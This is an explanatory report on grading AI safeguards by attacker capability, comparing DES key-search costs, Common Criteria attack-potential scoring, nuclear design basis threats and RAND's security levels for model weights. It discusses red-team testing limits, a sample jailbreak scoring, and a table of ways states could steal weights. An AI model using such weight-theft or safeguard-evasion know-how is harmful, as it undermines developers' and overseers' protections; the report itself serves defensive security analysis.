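# AI Safeguards Against Well-Resourced Attackers: How Defences Are Graded and What Safety Claims Should Say

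## What a safeguard's guarantee says about the attacker

AI safeguards are measures to stop people from stealing an AI system, misusing it, or breaking rules about it unnoticed. They include access controls around a trained model, filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of user accounts, and proposed methods for checking whether a country is keeping to an AI agreement. A safeguard that stops an amateur can fail against a crime syndicate, a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service. Any guarantee about a safeguard therefore applies only to certain attackers, whether or not the company or agency giving it names them.

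*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated the cost of an attack on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher that was then perhaps the most widely used of all. DES scrambles a message with a secret 56-bit key, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The attack is the crudest possible, which is to try keys until one works. Only the attacker's means change between the rows below.

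| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Average time to find a key | Cost per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $400 | One programmable chip | 38 years | $5,000 |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 556 days | $5,000 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 3 hours | $38 |
| Large company | $10 million | Custom chips | 6 minutes | $38 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 12 seconds | $38 |

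The hobbyist would give up long before the chip found the key, while the agency could read the message almost as it arrived. Whether DES was secure therefore depended on the attacker. Schneier (1999) argued in *Attack Trees* that "secure" has no meaning until someone answers "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" Time matters here because Blaze and colleagues expected that the $10,000 attacker, who needed a year and a half in 1995, would need less than a week ten years later, simply because computing gets cheaper.

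### The parts of an adversary model

An adversary model describes an attacker's goal, budget, time, skill, knowledge of the design, access, number of attempts and willingness to be caught. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) described adversaries by their resources, access and risk tolerance, and proposed countermeasures only for attacks that such an adversary could mount and would want to. NIST, the US standards institute, grades adversaries on capability, intent and targeting in its 2012 guide to risk assessment.

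A safeguard's guarantee should first specify the attacker's goal, since a safeguard can be strong against one aim and irrelevant to another. Even a good filter on the developer's own service does nothing to stop someone from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights and noted that a thief needs little else beyond computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

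Attackers who have one of budget, time and skill often have the others, and can to some extent substitute one for another. In the DES case, doubling the hardware halves the time needed to find the key. Time is probably the hardest of the three to imitate in a test, because a red team (people or programs that attack a safeguard with permission) works to a deadline. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

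An attacker may be a stranger on the internet, a paying customer with more access, or an insider with the most. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who attacks or whom others use for an attack. NIST separates ordinary insiders from trusted and privileged ones. An insider may start out loyal and later be bribed or extorted. RAND lists both as ways to steal weights, along with planting a candidate in the hiring process, and the experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

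An attacker's willingness to be caught matters a great deal and is easy to overlook. Schneier observed that bored graduate students rarely try bribery or blackmail, while organised crime has people who will go to jail and terrorists may be ready to die. This willingness does not rise or fall steadily with the attacker's strength. On NIST's scale of intent, the lowest grades describe vandals and opportunists who do not care about detection. Adversaries in the higher grades care very much, because they want to stay inside the system. Those at the top care about exposure only to the extent that it would hinder their goal. An account ban or an audit log may deter a careful spy but do little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

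A useful adversary model also identifies the attackers a safety claim does not cover. NIST's template for listing adversaries has an "In Scope" column, to be filled with yes or no. An attacker is in scope if the safety claim covers them. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this computer security practice to AI and argue that negative guarantees, meaning what a system does not protect against, matter as much as positive ones.

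*Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* argues that estimating the attacker's strength is a poor way to set a security margin, because organisations find it very difficult to identify their attackers and even harder to gauge how powerful they are. It instead picks a margin that seems to have been adequate in the past (DES, for commercial use, until 1982) and extrapolates from it. This works tolerably for key lengths, but it still relies on an unstated adversary model, since calling DES adequate for commercial use in 1982 assumes something about who was attacking businesses then.

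AI developers have to decide which attackers are worth the expense of stopping, a decision cryptographers can avoid. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys and makes almost no work for the user, so Blaze and colleagues could recommend 90 bits for everybody, far more than even the intelligence agency could break. AI developers have no comparably easy way to strengthen their safeguards. RAND points out, for example, that commercial models have to stay online for customers, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

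### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

The traditional advice is to assume that the attacker knows everything except the key. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. In the modern form of the principle, as defined in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), security must lie only in the choice of keys, and the defender treats everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas extends the idea to any security system. Every secret is a possible point of failure, so a defender should keep few of them and make them easy to replace.

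Model weights fit this advice badly. Like a key, they must stay secret, but replacing them after a theft does not help because the thief still has a working model. The architecture is closer to the part of a system that Kerckhoffs said should not need to be secret. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorise it and many more people need to know it, so a defender should assume that a serious attacker has it.

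Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a design can slow attackers down, since they must first work out what they are facing, but object to obscurity as the main defence. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, go further with a game-theoretic model in which hackers each choose a system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit or sell them. Only closed systems cost anything to examine. Bad hackers expect a larger reward, so they are more willing to bear that cost, and closing a system therefore deters good hackers more than bad ones. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers in the game, a bad one is more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. They add that AI companies have recently used similar arguments for obscurity to justify secrecy about their models.

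The proof is good evidence about a crowd of flaw-hunters but weaker evidence about a state. To isolate the effect of incentives, Park and Park assume that good and bad hackers have the same spread of skill, and a top intelligence service doesn't fit that assumption. The entry cost in their model still suggests that obscurity screens out attackers who cannot or will not spend what it takes to get past it, but not a state that has already chosen its target.

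### Attackers who change their approach

A fixed attacker uses the same method whatever the defender does. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes approach in response, which NIST calls "threat shifting". Schneier gives the example of a safe, with invented prices. For an attacker without special equipment, the cheapest way in is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the safe becomes four times as expensive to open for a fixed attacker who only uses bribes. An adaptive attacker instead hires thugs to make threats, for $60,000.

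The same point weakens the 38-year figure in the DES table, which assumes a hobbyist who patiently searches for keys. Discussing the email encryption program PGP, Schneier noted that recording the victim's keystrokes is much easier than breaking the cipher, and that longer keys don't prevent it. Likewise, if an AI safeguard blocks every attack on a stored list from last year, that is evidence only about fixed attackers.

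### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts on a safeguard and none succeeds. The chance of success per attempt, p, need not be zero. A run of 300 failures has probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives a p of just under 1%. At any higher rate the team would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. (The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean attempts.)

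If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Even at 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

The 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean tests are too few to show that. To keep the attacker's chance of at least one success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the rate per attempt would have to be under about 1 in 20,000, and showing that with the same confidence would take some 58,000 clean tests. Only automated attacks could plausibly reach that number. RAND gives a similar warning about its own expert estimates of how feasible various attacks are. Each score applies to a single operation, and the chance that at least one operation succeeds rises when many are likely.

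Real attempts are seldom independent, which can lower or raise the attacker's overall chance of success. A thousand near-copies of one failed trick may be little more likely to succeed than the original. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so attempt 900 may be much better than attempt 9.

### When the testers are weaker than the attacker

A worse problem with the 1% is that it bounds only how often that particular team gets through, with its skills, tools and hours. A stronger attacker's attempts come from a different population, so no number of failed attempts by the weaker team can bound the stronger attacker's success rate.

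Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say that any test for misuse requires evaluators who are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think evaluators can likely outdo amateurs but might not match nation-states, and outsiders cannot easily check because states' best capabilities are classified. They also give an example of how much the tester matters. On a benchmark of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5%. When another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. That test measured a model's abilities rather than a safeguard's strength, but a safeguard's score depends on the tester in the same way. A weaker team may miss some attacks entirely. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and eight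 of them are likely feasible only for the two strongest of its five attacker classes.

Developers increasingly put such evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Testers can gain an edge over attackers by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this edge lasts only while attackers cannot get the weights. A safety case about misuse can therefore depend on the claim that attackers cannot steal the weights, and in that case it fails against any attacker who can.

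### What one more attack costs

Analysts commonly judge whether an attack is feasible by its price. For example, RAND cites an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser. Such a figure is misleading for states because, as RAND notes, they routinely build and maintain tools that they can use many times. The total cost of an attack includes building the capability, but for a state that already has it, the relevant figure is the marginal cost of one more attack.

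The DES machine shows how much the total cost of an attack can differ from its cost per key. The machine costs $300 million and finds a key every 12 seconds, so in three years of continuous use it finds about 7.9 million keys at $38 each. Blaze and colleagues thought the expense was hard to justify for a single target but entirely reasonable against a cipher used around the world. Once the machine exists, a company can't assume it is safe because nobody would spend $300 million to read its mail, since the relevant figure is the $38 per key.

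In 2016 the FBI similarly used money to obtain a skill it lacked. It paid a contractor for a way to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The price was under $1 million, according to Reuters' *The FBI Paid Less Than People Thought to Hack the San Bernardino* (2016), and the bureau could unlock other phones of the same model and software version without paying again. It did not know how the technique worked.

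A secret tool can be reused only on some targets, and each use risks exposing it. DW's *FBI admits limited iPhone hacking capacity* (2016) reported that the FBI's director, James Comey, described the purchase as a tool for "a narrow slice of phones". The price of an attack is therefore most misleading when a safeguard relies on widely used software or hardware, because a state may already own the tool. When the attacker would have to build something new for a single target, the total cost is closer to the right figure.

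## How chip certifiers and nuclear regulators specify the attacker

Makers of security chips and operators of nuclear plants both work to a written description of the attacker. Chip certifiers score attacks by the effort they take, and certify that no attack below a certain score works. Nuclear regulators describe an attacking force and require each site to be able to defeat it.

### Scoring an attack under Common Criteria

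Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products, from the chips in bank cards to office printers. The developer chooses the level of certificate it wants and hires an accredited laboratory to test the product. In May 2026, 18 countries issued certificates and a further 18 accepted them (Onmanorama, *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)*, 2026). The European Union built its first cybersecurity certification scheme on Common Criteria (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026).

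Laboratories grade attacks by "attack potential", the effort an attacker needs to find a flaw and exploit it. They calculate it from five factors, using the points in the Common Criteria manual, *CEM:2022*.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for limits of two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
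| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the first search for a flaw to the end of the attack. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also knows the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" means people from clearly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Knowledge counts as restricted if the developer shares it only under non-disclosure agreements, sensitive if only certain teams have it, and critical if only a few individuals do.

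The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. Access is easy if the attacker needs it for less than a day and uses fewer than ten samples, and difficult if the attacker needs it for at least a month or uses at least 100 samples. If the attacker cannot get enough access, the attack counts as impossible. Specialised equipment is anything an attacker can buy or build without undue effort. Bespoke equipment may need to be specially made, be very expensive or be restricted in who can have it.

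The total places the attack in a band. The scheme has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the band determines which of these levels a product fails if the attack works.

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels the attack defeats | Levels it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
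| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None | All |

The levels also differ in how thoroughly the evaluator searches for flaws. For AVA_VAN.1 and 2, the evaluator needs to know only the kinds of flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the evaluator also searches conference papers and university theses, and at the top two levels examines all the design evidence using a method fixed in advance. At AVA_VAN.5, that evidence includes the detailed implementation. The evaluator therefore starts with information that most attackers would have to steal, an advantage of the kind Barnett and Thiergart want testers to have.

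Buyers usually see a different label, the evaluation assurance level or EAL, which bundles AVA_VAN with other requirements. EAL2 and EAL3 both include AVA_VAN.2. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a testing company's list, has Kyocera office machines at EAL2 and an OpenText multifactor login product at EAL3. Both levels promise resistance only to Basic attackers. That may well be enough for an office printer, but a company that relies on the login product to keep out spies would be relying on a promise that nobody made. (Both entries carry 2026 numbers and use the 2022 manual, although a new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May.)

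### One attack and the certificates that cover it

In an invented example, an attacker measures a chip's power consumption while it computes and works out its secret key from the measurements. The attack takes two months of work (7 points) by one expert (6), a document that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3), a few hours with a handful of chips (1) and power-analysis tools (4). The total is 21, so the attack needs High attack potential.

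A chip that fell to this attack would fail AVA_VAN.5 but could still pass AVA_VAN.4, which requires resistance only to Moderate attackers. An evaluator who found the flaw would record it as a "residual vulnerability", meaning a known weakness that only an attacker stronger than the one in the claim could exploit. But the evaluator might never find it. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators need not test for such flaws. A chip with an AVA_VAN.4 certificate may therefore be vulnerable to High attacks, whether or not the laboratory knows about them.

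An attacker with more money can use it to save time. If the attacker adds a specialist from a second field, builds a bespoke measuring rig and so finishes in a week, the score is 1 + 8 + 3 + 1 + 7 = 20. The attack is about eight times faster, but its rating hardly changes. This is sensible because the Common Criteria manual treats the factors as partial substitutes for one another.

The grading is least reliable near the boundary between bands. If the non-disclosure document turned out to be on the internet, the original attack would drop to 18 points, become Moderate and defeat AVA_VAN.4 as well. Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table. A chip whose design is a modified version of a public one might get 1 or 2 points for knowledge instead of 3, which gives a total of 19 or 20, and the certificate then depends on that one-point judgement.

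### What the sum leaves out

According to the manual, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adjusted them in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers products such as the secure modules that guard encryption keys. Better values would help, but no choice of values can remove the problems created by adding up unlike things.

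An attack that needs one expert, public information, unlimited access, ordinary equipment and more than six months of work scores 25 points, 19 for time and 6 for expertise. That rates it Beyond High, so even the top certificate, AVA_VAN.5, doesn't cover it. The time needed is an obstacle for a hobbyist, but a state intelligence service only has to pay one salary for a year. A chip with an AVA_VAN.5 certificate may resist such a service, but the certificate is not evidence that it does. Every attack that takes more than six months also gets the same 19 points for time, whether it takes seven months or seven years.

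The sum also misjudges attacks that involve insiders. Suppose an attack takes a proficient person one day with ordinary equipment and easy access, but requires critical information that only a few individuals have. It scores 3 + 11 + 1 = 15, which is Moderate, and a product certified at AVA_VAN.3 may remain open to it. For someone who already has the information, the remaining effort is worth only 4 points, which is Basic. The 11 points measure how hard it is for an outsider to obtain the information, so they overstate the protection against anyone who can bribe one of its holders.

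The score also measures how hard the first attack is. According to the manual, finding a flaw will normally produce a step-by-step script that works on other copies of the product. A state that has spent the two months on one chip can attack the next with much less effort, as the owner of the DES machine could with each further key.

Scorers can also make mistakes, as one of the manual's own examples shows. In it, an attacker guesses another user's four-digit number at an unguarded terminal. There are 5,026 permitted numbers and the terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so a successful attack takes about 42 hours on average. The 2022 text scores this at 1 point. By the manual's own definitions, the score should be 5, with 1 point for the work and 4 for access lasting more than a day, which counts as moderate. The error makes no difference here, because an attack worth 1 or 5 points defeats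 every level, but it would matter at a score of 19 or 20.

Evaluators do not score every attack. They leave out weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithm and check only that the product implements it correctly. They may also leave out attacks that the product's surroundings are assumed to prevent. For example, if the developer specifies that only authorised users can touch the device, tampering by anyone else may drop out of scope. The value of the certificate then depends on the customer keeping other people away from the device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Common Criteria*, advises buyers to consider the vendor's reputation and country of origin as well as this kind of technical assessment when they judge risk.

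A certificate can also go out of date as attacks become easier. If someone published a tool for the 21-point attack, a proficient person might carry it out in a week with public information, easy access and the same specialised equipment. That makes 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9 points, which is Basic, and the attack would now defeat every level. The certificate would not change by itself. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* list, which tracks the scheme's certificates, gives a product certified in 2026 an archive date in 2031. The Swedish body asks for a fresh search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between the first search and the final report, but that protects the buyer only up to the day of issue. The scheme has procedures for reassessing a product later, but a buyer who wants to know about today's attackers has to check whether anyone has used those procedures.

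Standards bodies are beginning to extend the method to AI. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) is a project for an attack-potential table covering image recognition by deep learning, in uses such as face recognition and autonomous driving. A March 2026 statement from CCUF (2026), the scheme's users' forum, lists the project alongside a broader item on evaluating AI functions. The existing table gives an idea of how a chatbot might be rated. Suppose one expert with an ordinary computer and freely available accounts needs two weeks to find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model past its restrictions. The attack scores 2 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 8, which is Basic. A product vulnerable to the attack would fail at every level.

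### Levels defined by attackers and levels defined by features

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, such as those that run factories and power stations. It has four security levels, which are separate from the five that RAND defined for model weights. Each describes a kind of violation or attacker:

| IEC 62443 level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
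| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to control systems and high motivation |

The standard then lists the security requirements for each level. The IEC descriptions include motivation, but Common Criteria gives no points for it. The Common Criteria manual discusses motivation and concludes that it is hard to turn into a probability of attack. The IEC descriptions also don't put a figure on "moderate resources", so a plant owner may think of $50,000 and a supplier of $5 million, and both can claim to mean level 3.

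FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys), also has four levels, but defines them by required features. For hardware, level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, such as a broken seal. At level 3, the module must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens its cover. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and defences against abnormal voltage and temperature.

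A laboratory can check a feature more easily than it can estimate what an attacker could do. For example, it can open the cover and see whether the keys are erased. The buyer doesn't learn from this check how much money or skill it would take to get past the feature. A list of features is good evidence of what the developer did, but claiming that the product would stop a crime syndicate or a state takes a further argument. IEC 62443 needs a similar argument, since someone had to decide that its level 4 requirements would stop a level 4 attacker. Common Criteria does more to test whether the product would stop an attacker, because evaluators attack it.

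### Writing the nuclear design basis threat

Nuclear regulators start by describing the attacker in a design basis threat, a profile of the adversary that a site's protection must be able to defeat. The profile covers the adversary's "type, composition, and capabilities", according to *Design-basis threat* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear activities in the United States. Operators use the profile to decide where to put guards, barriers and alarms.

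International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance makes the state responsible for writing the design basis threat. Intelligence services, police and other agencies first assess who might attack nuclear sites and with what capabilities. The regulator or another competent authority then decides which of those capabilities operators must be able to defeat. Operators therefore don't choose which attacker they must defend against, whereas a chip developer under Common Criteria can apply for evaluation at a lower level.

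In the United States, the NRC writes the profile for civilian plants and says its regulations have contained one since 1979. eCFR's *Purpose and scope* gives the current rule, 10 CFR 73.1, as of July 2026. The rule covers attackers who want to release radiation through sabotage or steal material usable in weapons. In both cases, they may come in one group or several, through one entrance or many. They have military training, are "willing to kill or be killed" and know enough to find the equipment they need to hit. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, and may use land vehicles or boats.

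The attackers also have help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join in the violence. The rule separately lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack. Some licence holders are exempt from parts of the list, such as planning for a bomb on a boat. The NRC (2007) requires defence "with high assurance" against the threats that apply to a site.

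This adversary model is unusually complete. It specifies the attacker's goal, skill, knowledge, access and willingness to die, and it combines an outside assault with inside help, which many models treat separately. But the rule doesn't give the size of the attacking force, the weight of the bomb or the details of the cyber attack. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) explained that these details are in separate documents, which contain classified and other protected information and are not public.

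The case for secrecy is that if the public rule gave the exact number of attackers a site must defeat, a terrorist group would know to bring more. Common Criteria can publish its thresholds because an attacker who knows that a chip has an AVA_VAN.4 certificate still needs the two months, the expert and the equipment. At a nuclear site, exceeding the threshold may take only a few more recruits.

Because details of the profile are secret, the public cannot tell whether it reflects the threat or the operators' budgets. The NRC limits the profile to adversaries that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against, so the description of the attacker depends partly on the defender's means. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NRC had revised the profile after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It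 found that the NRC's way of taking industry comments made some changes appear to be based on what the industry thought feasible to defend against. The GAO's auditors could raise this concern because they had access to protected documents that an ordinary reader of the rule cannot see.

### Testing a site with mock attacks

The NRC tests power plants with "force-on-force" exercises. A team of mock attackers with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach, and simulate destroying, equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to run such exercises at each plant at least once every three years. They test things a checklist cannot, such as whether the guards reach their positions before the attackers do.

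Defenders can also prepare for these exercises. In 2003 the GAO found that plants had added guards or barriers for them, and that the mock attackers had unrealistic weapons and no training in terrorist tactics. The exercises had also not tested the limits of the design basis threat. Passing therefore did not show that a plant's usual defences could stop the attacker described in the design basis threat.

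The NRC has since made the exercises more realistic by using a trained team of attackers. It still has to give plants notice, so that guards with live ammunition don't mistake the exercise for a real assault and a second shift can protect the plant while the first takes part. Real attackers can choose a time when the guards aren't expecting them. The exercise therefore measures the defence close to its best, and it is safer to assume that ordinary performance is somewhat worse.

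Exercises are also few. As with any red team, ten independent exercises without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. "High assurance" must therefore rest mostly on other evidence, such as analysis of how long each barrier delays an intruder. A pass is also weak evidence that the defences would stop a force larger than the one in the profile.

### Who answers for a stronger attacker

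A design basis threat makes the operator responsible for handling threats up to a specified profile. The IAEA holds that responsibility for nuclear security within a country rests entirely with the state, so the government must deal with threats beyond that profile, and may use its police, armed forces and intelligence services to do so.

Under the US rule 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), applicants for a nuclear plant licence need no design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the rule after an objector argued that planned reactors in Florida should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. A separate NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts*, repeats the exemption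 for a newer type of licence.

The design basis threat sets a limit based on the attacker's capability, while 50.13 sets one based on the attacker's identity. A small team of foreign commandos could fall within the design basis threat even though 50.13 exempts the plant from defending against them. In practice the guards would fight them without first establishing their nationality. The exemption matters for expensive precautions that only a foreign military would make necessary, such as armour against missiles. Limits based on identity are much harder to apply to computer attacks, because the victim may not learn for years, if ever, who was responsible.

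A larger gap in 50.13 is that it relieves the operator without giving the job to anyone else. The NRC has filled this gap in one case, attacks using airliners. When it revised the design basis threat in 2007, it left out deliberate crashes by large aircraft, reasoning that the federal government was responsible for stopping them through airline security and the military. Two years later it nevertheless required reactors to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) records. Operators therefore have to prepare for an aircraft attack that they aren't required to stop. It seems sensible to divide the job this way, with an attacker out of scope for prevention but still in scope for limiting the damage.

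AI developers who exclude states from their security claims face the same question of who will defend against them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and sketched three for AI. Only the strictest, a set of standards that the government would enforce by law, includes goals for protection against nation-states. Under this regime, the government would also run its own penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). The researchers expect it to provide the most security and cost the industry the most. They also suggest a voluntary approach that would give developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting.

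The nuclear division of labour would not transfer completely to AI. A government has fewer chances to intercept an intrusion into a company's servers than an air force has to intercept a plane before it reaches a reactor, because the company controls the network and may be the only one able to see the attack. Limiting the damage is also harder, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights.

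## RAND's scale of attackers and security levels for AI model weights

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security both describes attackers, as nuclear regulators do, and scores attacks, as chip certifiers do. It divides attacking operations into five classes, rates how feasible each way of stealing weights is for each class, and sets out a level of defence to match each class. Some AI developers now use these levels in their security policies.

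### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though its report's conclusion says 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and eight of those fourteen worked in information security. The rest were six government national security staff, six security industry experts, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

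RAND used the interviews and the literature to list 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers, breaking into buildings and recruiting spies. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list of published cases alone would have missed some of what states can do. Because some of the evidence is not public, readers have to take a few entries on trust.

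The experts then scored each method for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), for a total of 190 scores. RAND showed them its draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. RAND disregarded an opinion only if known cases contradicted it. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, so a typical score probably reflects far fewer than 32 opinions.

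### The five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacity, or OC, and numbers them from 1 to 5. The figures are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
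| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for the insider, access to sensitive systems | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications | Standard operations by many intelligence agencies |
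| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. The same intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how much it wants what each company has. A developer that says it can withstand "state attackers" therefore hasn't specified how much effort by a state it can withstand.

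Because the figures are upper limits, a $50 million operation exceeds OC4's limit and counts as OC5. OC5's limit is 100 times OC4's, so a system that could stop every OC4 operation might still fail against an attacker with a twentieth of the largest OC5 budget.

The budgets also leave out what the attacker already has. A budget of $10 million for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, which would cover little more than their salaries. OC4 is dangerous because of the infrastructure and legal powers that the state brings to the operation. So a developer could spend $10 million on a red team and still not have tested itself against OC4.

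### What a feasibility score assumes

One of the 38 methods is to find and use a single zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. RAND scores this method 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2, 4 for OC3, and 5 for OC4 and OC5. The 4 means something narrower than that a crime syndicate would probably manage to steal a developer's weights with a zero-day.

The score describes one operation by whichever actor in the class is best at that method, against an average technology company with only widely available security. If the method targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the score assumes that the victim has it. The attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. It describes feasibility in 2024,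 and attackers' abilities have changed since then.

Because of these assumptions, the scores probably overstate how easy it is to attack a developer with much better security than the average company. Any single score also understates the overall risk to a developer that many groups want to steal from. The table is most useful for comparing methods and attackers, and it can't be used to calculate the chance that someone will steal a particular developer's weights.

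An armed break-in scores only 1 for OC3, which is surprising because that class includes well-resourced terrorist organisations. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, requires power plants to prepare for an attack by a trained, armed group with inside help. RAND's experts may have thought that terrorists could storm an office but would not be willing to do so for model weights. If so, the score depends on how much terrorists value the weights, which could change as models improve.

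### Attacks that weaker testers cannot reproduce

RAND counts an attack method as feasible for a class of attacker if the method scores above 1 for that class. RAND writes that, by this rule, eight methods are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table contains at least nine, because military takeover becomes feasible only at OC5.

| Way to steal weights | OC1 to OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
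|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor in the products or algorithms that control access | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction (recovering the weights by querying the model) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from leaked signals, such as radio emissions) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
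| Organisational leverage attacks | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

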